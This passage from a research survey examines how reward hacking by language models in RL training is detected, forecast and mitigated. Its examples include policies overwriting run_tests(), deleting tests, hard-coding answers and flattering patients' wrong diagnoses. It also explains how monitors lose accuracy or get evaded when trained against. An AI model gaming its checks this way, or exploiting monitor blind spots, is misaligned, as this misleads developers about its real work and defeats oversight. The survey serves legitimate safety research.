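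*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems according to what the model did in each one. The model could revise its code over up to three turns, and in some attempts it could also edit the visible tests. GPT-5.4 judged most attempts by looking for edited tests, hard-coded outputs and similar shortcuts in the final files. A rule labelled the rest as honest because they had failed and left the tests unchanged. A person helped by an LLM checked 305 attempts and agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

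The labels treat a shortcut as cheating even if it fails. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another. The agent earns no reward, so its attempt is not a hack in the sense used so far, but it has tried to cheat. Labelling this attempt as honest would train the probe to miss behaviour that a developer wants it to detect.

Jiang's team measured how much this matters using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a monitor scores a random shortcut attempt higher than a random honest attempt at the same problem. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the tasks with editable tests, monitors trained on all shortcut attempts averaged between 0.962 and 0.998. Those trained only on successful exploits averaged between 0.133 and 0.650, so many of them tended to rank honest attempts as more suspicious than shortcut attempts.

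The training data explains this reversal. It contained 11,003 shortcut attempts with editable tests, but only 294 were successful exploits, so about 97% of the attempts became examples of honest behaviour under the narrower definition. The difference was much smaller with read-only tests because most of the shortcut attempts there worked.

Labelling attempts to cheat makes the monitor better at recognising cheating, but its flag rate then no longer measures the hacked share, because it also includes shortcuts that failed and shortcuts in programs that solved the problem anyway. The tasks with read-only tests produced 150 programs that solved the problem but also contained a shortcut.

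### Detection quality and cost

HACKTRACE's main activation monitor reads two of the model's layers, scores every token, and averages the eight highest scores. A combined version adds other ways of pooling the activations and 22 simple features of the final code and tests. Jiang and colleagues compared these with a prompted Qwen3-8B monitor and a self-report probe. The probe reruns the model with a question about whether it was truthful, then reads its activations after a fixed "Yes".

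| Monitor | AUC | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |
| Features of the final files only | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 ms |
| Activations only | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 459 | 30.8 ms |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 ms |

The combined monitor is accurate and takes little compute, but the features of the final files do nearly as well alone. These shortcuts leave visible traces in the code, and the input to the judge that supplied the labels also included some of the same features. Activations are more useful before the code is complete. With three-quarters of the final turn written, the activation monitor had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a self-report probe.

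At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts, the combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts. If only 1% of attempts were shortcuts, about half its flags would still be false alarms. A monitor like this might also flag an agent for correcting a test that was wrong or for adding a special case the problem requires.

The researchers prompted the agent to pass "by any means necessary" and, in the read-only tasks, explicitly allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print their answers. When they removed this permission, the cheating rate in those tasks fell to about 1%. The results show that activations can reveal openly encouraged shortcuts, but they don't show how well activations reveal cheating that a model has reason to hide. Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor as a training penalty, which gives the policy a reason to evade it.

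Activation probes did less well in GRIFT's experiments, where the F1 of a linear classifier trained on hidden states to detect copied mathematics answers stayed around 0.5. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. HACKTRACE's training data included 26,329 attempts with shortcuts visible in the code, while the mathematics model copied a number and wrote a plausible solution around it. A probe's high accuracy on one kind of hack is therefore not a good reason to trust it on another.

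### What each signal requires

The choice of method depends largely on access. An outside auditor may be able to run TRACE without seeing the model's parameters, if the service lets them continue from partly written reasoning. The other methods need probabilities, gradients or activations, which the developer has but may not share. A run-level signal in the table can help decide when to stop training, and a rollout-level signal can also help select responses to audit.

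| Signal | Access needed | Labels needed | Main cost | Run or rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Partial reasoning, forced answers and the training verifier | None, but the starting policy must be mostly honest | Several short answers at every cut | Rollout; the average describes a run |
| Self-internalization gap | The policy's probabilities and the rubric | None | 3,000 answers per checkpoint, each scored with and without the rubric | Run |
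| GRIFT | Gradients | 32 responses, 16 from each group | A gradient for every response; reported at 2.82 minutes per sample | Rollout |
| Sparse-autoencoder monitor | Activations | Text from a model trained to hack and a control model | Training the autoencoders, then a small calculation per token | Rollout, with a score for each token |
| HACKTRACE | Activations; the combined version also needs the final files | 133,009 labelled attempts in the study | 3 to 8 ms per attempt after training | Rollout, including unfinished ones |

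## Predicting hacking before it becomes common

A detector can flag only hacks that a policy has already produced, while a forecast estimates whether and when rare hacks will spread. In the Countdown-Code experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, even a perfect detector would have found almost no hacks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B at first, but Qwen later came to hack almost every problem and Llama hacked hardly any.

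### How a rare hack gets reinforced

Suppose a policy produces a particular hack once in 10,000 responses. The chance that a batch of 256 independent rollouts contains at least one is

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. Someone who read the whole batch would usually find nothing. But a run of 200 such steps produces 51,200 rollouts. Even if training never made the hack more likely, about five of them would be hacks, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

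A single hack may be enough for hacking to start spreading, because GRPO strongly reinforces a hack that is the only response in its group to pass. If all the other responses solve the problem, the hack's advantage is zero. How fast a rare hack spreads therefore depends on how often other responses to the same prompts earn reward.

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest. They secretly rewarded one word per run and counted the steps until half the stories contained it:

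| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to reinforce, though rarer ones take longer to become common. The trend is clear, but the experiment did not test very low rates. Even "Tuesday", the rarest word tested, was 16 times as common as a one-in-10,000 hack. The three lowest rates also match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so they may be quite imprecise.

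The visible task, as well as the starting frequency, affects how quickly a hack becomes common. In a second experiment, the hidden word was always "silver", but the visible task varied. The word took 38 steps to reach 50% when a response had to pass every visible check, which the model almost never managed, and 77 steps when the model could gradually improve on seven checks.

Other researchers forecast rare outputs from a finished model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risks grow as a model answers more queries, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst-case risk on the rest. Forecasting is harder during reinforcement learning because the probability of a hack changes at every training step, partly depending on which hacks the policy happened to produce earlier.

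### Simulating a run in advance

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking before a training run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Their dataset covers 325 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, under 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

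Most runs used the loophole in which a program can overwrite run_tests(). In the other 20 runs, a program could pass by handling only the examples shown in the prompt. For the run_tests() loophole, the team also counted failed attempts to weaken the tests and correct programs that came with a weakened test function as hacking. Their hacking rate therefore includes more cases than the hacked share.

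For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that a response is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. It doesn't simulate the model's parameters. The starting probabilities come from responses that the target model writes before training. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules, randomly draws an outcome for each rollout, and weights the outcomes by their advantages, as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, because a trick learned on one problem can carry over to others. A few real runs are used to set the strength of these effects.

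The updates apply to the logarithm of the odds, which helps explain why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose 20% of responses to a problem are correct, 1% are hacks and 79% fail in other ways. If training multiplies the odds of a hack relative to other failures by about 7.4, and leaves the odds of a correct response relative to those failures unchanged, the share of hacks rises from 1% to 7%. Multiplying by the same factor again raises it to 36%, and a third time to 80%.

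For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one random problem order. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each. They had also trained ten real models with each recipe, so they could compare SimHack against a demanding standard, which was how well five real runs predict the other five.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
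|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation of predicted and actual onset | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can predict onset better than the median of five real runs because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, which makes that median noisy. SimHack was only slightly better at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer.

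Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate. When hacking never reaches 50%, the team records the length of the run as the onset, so both methods probably predicted correctly that there would be no onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would still be lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

Whether SimHack saves compute is harder to judge. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so SimHack could save compute after three recipes. But that leaves out the responses needed to estimate the starting probabilities. The larger model had to write 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or just over a million in total, about 20 times as many as in a 200-step run with 256 rollouts per step. The paper doesn't report how much compute this took. A hack that occurs once in 10,000 responses would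 appear about 100 times in a sample that large, so SimHack can predict hacking early partly because it searches far more responses before training than a run would produce.

### What the 96.6% delay measures

Deng's team also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on them. For comparison, they trained on four baseline orders: random, easiest problems first, most hack-prone first, and most hack-prone last.

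The average onset for the four chosen orders came 96.6% later than the baseline average. If the baselines averaged step 100, the chosen orders would average about step 197. This is a delay in onset, not a 96.6% reduction in hacking. By the team's definition, almost half of the rollouts could be hacks just before onset, although the abstract describes the delay as training longer "without hacking".

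Two of the baselines put easy or hack-prone problems first, so the baseline average is a fairly weak standard. The team also didn't train on any of the hand-designed orders it had rejected based on SimHack. The improvement could therefore come as much from the researchers' designs as from using the simulator to choose among them. The rank correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real onset across all eight orders is better evidence for the simulator.

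Accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms with the chosen orders, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 41.9%. The delay therefore did not impair learning of the task.

The easy-first order, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. More rollouts per problem also made hacking start earlier, probably because the policy had more chances to find the loophole.

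SimHack can also rank problems by how much a hack on one increases hacking on the others. The three highest-ranked problems all produced hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. A developer could use the ranking to choose which problems to inspect, but the team reports real training results only for reordering problems, not for removing the highest-ranked ones.

### What the policy knows about the tests

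Another approach is to measure what the policy has learned about its verifier. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) propose that a policy learns to distinguish what the verifier accepts from what is correct before it begins to exploit the difference often. They call this ability PRIME and divide it into three parts: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the tests would accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass.

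They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to everything, exit early, or change the test configuration. The researchers measured PRIME in three ways:

- **Written reasoning.** Two LLM judges scored the policy's chain of thought from 0 to 5 on each part.
- **Direct questions.** At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it might pass if it was wrong. The judges scored the answers on the same scale.
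- **Activations.** For each part, the researchers subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from those for high-scoring answers. They then measured how strongly the resulting direction appeared at other checkpoints.

The parts emerged in the same order in the direct questions and the activations:

| Ability | Step, direct questions | Step, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
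| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining an exploit | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. Nearly a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions drew out was missing from the chain of thought.

The activations have a small lead, but a developer could not have used it during this run because the researchers calculated the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. A live forecast would need directions from an earlier run in which hacking occurred.

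For their forecast, Beigi and colleagues use the share of known hacks on which the policy's answers score at least 4 on all three parts. When this PRIME score was about 0.15, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. At 0.35 it was about 40 steps away, and at 0.55 about 20. The score also helped to predict how severe the hacking would become. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later:

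| Current hacking rate | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that showed almost no hacking but had a high PRIME score later hacked more than checkpoints that were already hacking at 15–30% but had a low score. This is the most useful result in the paper, but it may have a simpler explanation. The PRIME score rises during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores probably tend to be later ones. In runs where hacking takes off at a similar time, the step number might predict later hacking nearly as well as the score does. The 200 checkpoints are also not 200 independent tests, since neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are very similar.

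A policy with a high PRIME score can recognise a hack but won't necessarily use one. When the researchers switched a policy that was already hacking to a reward based on the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the faulty reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of how quickly a policy could start hacking if the reward allowed it. In another experiment, removing the three activation directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests that they help cause hacking.

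### Estimating a hack from its reasoning

If a hack is too rare to sample, researchers can try to estimate its probability indirectly. Suppose that in one in a million responses, a policy begins its reasoning with a plan to fool the checker, and that it hacks in 20% of those responses. That opening adds 0.2 in a million to the hacking rate. Researchers can write the opening into the policy's reasoning, estimate the 20% from a small sample, and multiply it by the opening's probability.

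EleutherAI did this on its djinn coding problems with a method called reasoning interpolation. The group fine-tuned a copy of the policy on hacked solutions that contained no reasoning. This donor model then wrote its own reasoning before hacking, and the first words of that reasoning became openings for the original policy. Because the donor started as a copy, its openings were more natural to the policy than those from another model. The estimate, a form of importance sampling, is the average over responses of

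(1 for a hack, 0 otherwise) × (opening's probability under the policy ÷ its probability under the donor)

The group checked these estimates against hacks it had counted directly in GPT-OSS 20B:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacking rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000, and the last one shown is not a valid probability. A developer could not use these estimates to certify that a run was safe.

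The method missed most early hacks because the openings contained plans to cheat, while the policy's own hacks usually did not. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks had no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 16.7%. Beigi's team saw a similar change in the policy's reasoning about known hacks, which treated 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 but only 14% by step 200. Early hacks may therefore be closer to mistakes that training happens to reward, which would make them hard to predict by looking for intent.

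The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a slope to each exploit's estimates over the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether the hacking rate would ever exceed 10%. All six cases that exceeded 10% had higher slopes than the ten that did not, for an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.82 with openings from a donor in another model family and 0.52 with openings written by Claude.

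EleutherAI doubts that this perfect score would carry over to real training. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models fine-tuned on unrelated data, so the task was mostly to tell a model trained on hacks from one that wasn't. Of the 60 comparisons between a positive and a negative case, only 12 were between exploits in the same model. The group also used only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the slopes would predict anything in reinforcement learning.

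### Were the forecasts tested on anything new?

A forecast is most useful if it works on a run unlike those used to build it. The three methods went different distances towards that:

| Method | New recipes | New models | New loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | Yes, with the same pool of problems | From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, within one family | No; the team fitted it separately to each loophole |
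| PRIME score | Tested after changes to the reward, from a policy already hacking | Final scores compared across sizes and families, but not lead times | No; the forecast used known hacks |
| Reasoning interpolation | No reinforcement learning | Forecasts tested only on versions of GPT-OSS 20B | New to the policy's fine-tuning, but not to the donor |

SimHack has the strongest evidence, because Deng and colleagues fitted it without using the target runs and checked its forecasts against repeated real training. But it suits a developer who already knows about a loophole, can label its use, and cannot easily close it. Beigi and colleagues found that their activation directions could detect the three abilities almost as accurately on a kind of exploit they had left out when building the directions. They did not test whether the directions could forecast when a policy would start using an unfamiliar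 exploit.

All three methods also deal only with code, where a hack usually has a mechanism that someone can describe. Exploitation of a judge's bias may be harder to forecast, because a policy might learn a habit without being able to explain why it raises its reward. The onset of hacking also depends on the bias. In the CHERRL runs by Wang and colleagues, hacks based on tone or particular words tended to appear early and self-praise later.

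## Acting on the signal during training

A developer who finds hacking, or expects it soon, can stop the run, repair the reward, or act on individual responses. Each option requires different information, so a measurement that is good enough for one may not help with another.

| Action | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint | Whether the run as a whole is getting worse, and roughly since when |
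| Repair the reward or environment | What the loophole is |
| Drop or penalise rollouts | Which rollouts are probably hacks |
| Correct the update using audits | The true verdict on some accepted responses |

Stopping training requires the least detail about the hacking. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, the reference score peaked near step 240. A developer could have kept that checkpoint without identifying any hacked answers. But the loophole would remain, and a policy that resumes training with the same reward may well learn to exploit it again. When Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, it also changed the environments to keep the model from relearning the behaviour.

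A developer has to know what is wrong with a reward to repair it. Once someone notices that a response can redefine run_tests(), they can easily fix the problem by running the tests where the model's code can't replace them. A hacking rate alone doesn't identify the flaw, and a wrong diagnosis, like the detection agent's in one of the CHERRL runs, doesn't help either.

A monitor can raise many false alarms and still be useful for deciding which rollouts to drop. In the earlier example, only about 15% of the monitor's flags were right, but dropping every flagged rollout would remove just 5% of the honest data. The same evidence would be too weak to justify discarding a whole run. Missed hacks matter more than false alarms here, because training can strongly reinforce even one of them.

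### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues designed a correction for developers who can have an expert audit some accepted responses. It aims to make hacks less likely and correct responses more likely, while letting acceptance rise as fast as before. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate u, the gradient of the acceptance rate. This is the direction in which a change in the model's parameters raises acceptance fastest, and the verifier's rewards are enough to estimate it.
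2. Estimate v, the gradient of the probability of a hack. This step needs the audits.
3. Remove the part of v that points along u, which leaves c = v − (u·v ÷ ‖u‖²)u.
4. Subtract a multiple of c from the ordinary update, which becomes u − λc. The number λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a model has just two parameters, with u = (2, 0) and v = (1, 1). Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so the gradient for correct responses is u − v, or (1, −1). The ordinary update, (2, 0), raises hacks and correct responses at a rate of 2 each. Since u·v is 2 and ‖u‖² is 4, c is (1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0), or (0, 1). With λ = 3, the update becomes (2, −3). Hacks now fall at a rate of 1, correct responses rise at a rate of 5, and acceptance still rises at a rate of 4.

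A weaker correction may not be enough. With λ = 1, hacks in this example would still rise, at a rate of 1. In general, hacks fall and correct responses rise when

λ‖c‖² > u·v

The left-hand side is the rate at which the correction makes hacks less common, and the right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training makes them more common.

An expert can audit a random sample of the accepted responses instead of reading them all. If the sample is a quarter of the responses, each confirmed hack counts four times in the estimate of v, to account for hacks in the responses the expert didn't read. The estimate is right on average, but it gets noisier as audits become rarer, and a single noisy correction can be in the wrong direction.

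Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on the hacked share at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D ÷ 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training can push the policy towards hacks, and κ measures how well the correction keeps working as the policy changes. The first term is the remainder of the initial hacked share, which fades over time. The second term approaches D ÷ (4λκ), so if D is 1 and λκ is 2, the hacked share eventually stays at or below about 12.5%. A developer can't know D or κ in advance. In their bandit experiment, the researchers estimated both from the finished run.

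These guarantees assume exact gradients, audits that cover every hack the policy produces, and a verifier that never rejects correct answers. Partial coverage can still work if the audited hacks are similar enough to the others for c to point in a useful direction. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the correction could make accepted correct answers more common while the overall share of correct answers falls.

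The language model experiment used the task in which Qwen2-0.5B replaces digits and can pass by copying a faulty hint. The table gives averages over five runs, as percentages of all test responses. "Unprojected" means the researchers subtracted v itself, which amounts to penalising confirmed hacks.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5 | 39.1 |
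| Ordinary GRPO | 0% | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the audits. Projection mainly sped up early progress, and the unprojected correction ended slightly higher at both audit rates. With full auditing, the projected version was 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after 5 of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6% without projection. Acceptance also dipped early in four of the five unprojected runs.

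When auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, the projected correction needed an average of 72 audits per run. That is very few, but the task was favourable. The model could already solve nearly a third of the problems, the audits were never wrong, and there was only one planted hack. Each correction was also at least as large as the ordinary update. Someone auditing medical advice would face many kinds of hack and would sometimes misjudge an answer.

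Auditing fresh responses also matters. In a contextual bandit with a small neural network policy, the researchers audited a fixed set of responses, and hacks stayed common when that set included few of the hacks. In the language model experiment, they audited new responses from the current policy in every round.

### Rubric dropout

Some remedies need no labels. Yang and colleagues developed rubric dropout, which ignores a random part of each rubric during training. With ten criteria and 50% dropout, five randomly chosen criteria count towards the reward at each training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same five, because otherwise GRPO would compare responses scored on different criteria. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

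The idea is that a shortcut often depends on one or two criteria, whereas a better answer gains a little on many. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats that average by 1 point on each of four criteria. At 50% dropout, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's usually stays between 1 and 3. The noisier reward should slow learning of the shortcut. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. The reasoning would also fail for a shortcut that satisfied most of the rubric.

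The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600:

| Qwen3 model | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these comparisons, though each figure comes from one run and the best dropout rate varied. In a wider test on the largest medical model, 60% dropout did slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to criteria on which responses differed did even worse, scoring 27.0.

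Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't eliminate it. On science questions, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were close, at 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine and 67.5 and 69.8 in science. A developer who checked a good reference score every 20 steps and stopped at the peak would get much of the benefit without dropout. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't run those checks or who has to train for longer. Its advantage persisted in runs of two full passes through the data.

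Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as two criteria for clear structure. Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes both half the time. This raised the reference score further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Ten runs against each monitor

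Dropping or penalising rollouts needs a monitor that keeps working while the policy learns from its decisions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this in three environments with Qwen3-4B:

- **Coding.** The model solves LeetCode problems and can overwrite run_tests(), as in the experiment described at the start.
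- **Medical chat.** The patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong.
- **Biography.** The model writes a paragraph about a historical figure and earns reward for the number of facts, the proportion that are true, and overall quality. It can gain more from extra detail than it loses by making things up.

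The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. This is a major strength, because many results on reward hacking come from one to three runs. The researchers counted a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if its rate of correct responses fell below half the untrained model's.

The monitor was either a probe on the policy's activations, trained on data from other tasks, or an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. Each was set to flag about 5% of honest responses on validation data, and training penalised whatever it flagged. Most of the coding runs still ended in hacking. The models trained against the judge finished only slightly more accurate than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe finished slightly less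 accurate.

### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the responses' true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

Expected rewards explain the result at 90%. A hack earned about 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so hacking didn't pay. The coding rewards make it possible to reconstruct these figures. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests. If the penalty is also 3.0, a hack keeps 0.5 when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when the monitor misses it:

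0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

When hacking began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Without a monitor, they would earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0, or 1.55. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of them, the average falls by 0.3, to 1.25.

With the same rewards, and with equal error rates on hacks and honest work, honesty pays better whenever

monitor accuracy > 1 − (honest success rate ÷ 2)

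The monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time at a 35% success rate, and more than 75% of the time at a 50% success rate. The real monitors did no better than a monitor with 70% accuracy, which is too low in both cases.

Real monitors make systematic errors. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, but all the hacks it misses are of one kind. Every hack of that kind earns the full 3.5, far more than an honest attempt, so training reinforces it even though the average hack earns less than an honest attempt. Training against a monitor can therefore make its signal less reliable, however accurate it was at the start.

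This is why a judge's accuracy before training predicted so little. Four LLM judges scored about the same on the validation data, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

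### Penalties, screening and easier problems

Penalizing a flagged rollout trains the policy to avoid what it did. Screening drops the rollout from the update, so the policy doesn't learn from it. The difference matters most for false alarms, because a penalty then trains the policy to avoid good work, while screening only wastes a correct solution.

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the learning signal came from the monitor. For each response in the first 20 steps, they divided the size of the penalty by the rest of the reward, and averaged these ratios. A response that loses 0.3 to the penalty and earns 1.2 otherwise has a ratio of 0.25. Models hacked less in runs with a higher average, with a correlation of −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties didn't prevent hacking at all.

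Strong penalties carried their own risk. With probes, a higher ratio correlated with a greater loss of signal, though this correlation was much weaker (magnitude 0.24). In the most extreme setting, where the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. A chart of the hacking rate alone might make this failure look like a successful defence.

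Screening preserved the probe's signal, but the model still hacked in some of those runs. Screening did not help with LLM judges. The researchers therefore recommend using screening with probes, and using a monitor that catches more hacks even though it raises more false alarms.

Easier problems helped with or without a monitor. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard coding problems, and the model hacked in all ten unmonitored runs. When the researchers replaced some of the problems with easier ones, the starting success rate rose to 49%, and the model hacked in 60% of unmonitored runs. In the runs where it still hacked, it started about 70 steps later on average. Accuracy on the same test problems was also about 4 points higher. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just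 delayed it.

The reward calculation suggests why, since honest attempts earn more reward when they succeed more often. Wong's result is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking starts earlier when easy problems come first. That order only postpones the hard problems, whereas Wong's experiment replaced some of them with easier ones throughout the run.

### Whether the lessons carried over

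Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge, and to screening when the monitor was a probe. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training:

| Environment | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
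| Medical chat | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Biography | −9 points | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and didn't change with the judge. In the biography environment, the original judge had given no protection, but the improved one fully suppressed hacking. Both the lower threshold and the better judge were necessary.

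The biography probe transferred poorly. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking rose sharply. Easier problems and screening made it slightly worse, so the recommendations don't hold in every case.

An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed a reduction in reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The later version claims that only some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that no method fully removed it without affecting performance. The more cautious claim fits the results better. All the results come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought, in environments where the researchers already knew the loophole.

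### Keeping one measurement out of the reward

A developer who uses a monitor in training needs at least one other measurement that never affects the reward. Otherwise, a fall in the flag rate could mean less hacking or, as in the earlier example of drift, a less sensitive monitor.

A second LLM judge is a poor choice for this. In three coding runs that trained against Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same responses to three judges that weren't used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers suspect that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate, but three judges with the same weakness can't check each other. Complete hidden tests or expert audits are safer because they don't rely on an LLM's impression of the response.

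A low hacking rate doesn't prove that the monitor still works either. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three of their own coding runs and used it as a penalty. It suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones, but in the new runs it lost about as much of its signal as the original probes had.

The remedy is to audit the monitor again as training proceeds, including on responses it didn't flag. Suppose a run produces 12,800 rollouts in 50 steps, and the monitor flags 640 of them. An expert reads 50 random flagged rollouts and finds 20 hacks, then reads 100 random unflagged ones and finds 5. The estimated totals are

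640 × 40% = 256 flagged hacks

12,160 × 5% = 608 unflagged hacks

So about 864 rollouts, or 6.8%, are hacks, and the monitor now catches only about 30% of them. These estimates are rough because the unflagged sample contained only five hacks, but they are good enough to show that the monitor, which once caught 90%, needs replacing.

Audits used in a correction like the one by Moya and colleagues become part of training, so a developer should reserve some other audits for evaluation. Even choosing a checkpoint by its reference score puts slight optimization pressure on that score. The highest of 20 noisy scores will usually overstate the quality of its checkpoint, so it is worth testing that checkpoint again on new prompts.

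### What developers have promised and what they have measured

OpenAI's policy is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the chain of thought stays useful to monitors. In a 2026 announcement, reposted as CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company states this policy and admits that graders accidentally saw the reasoning during the training of some released models. OpenAI has since fixed the affected reward pathways.

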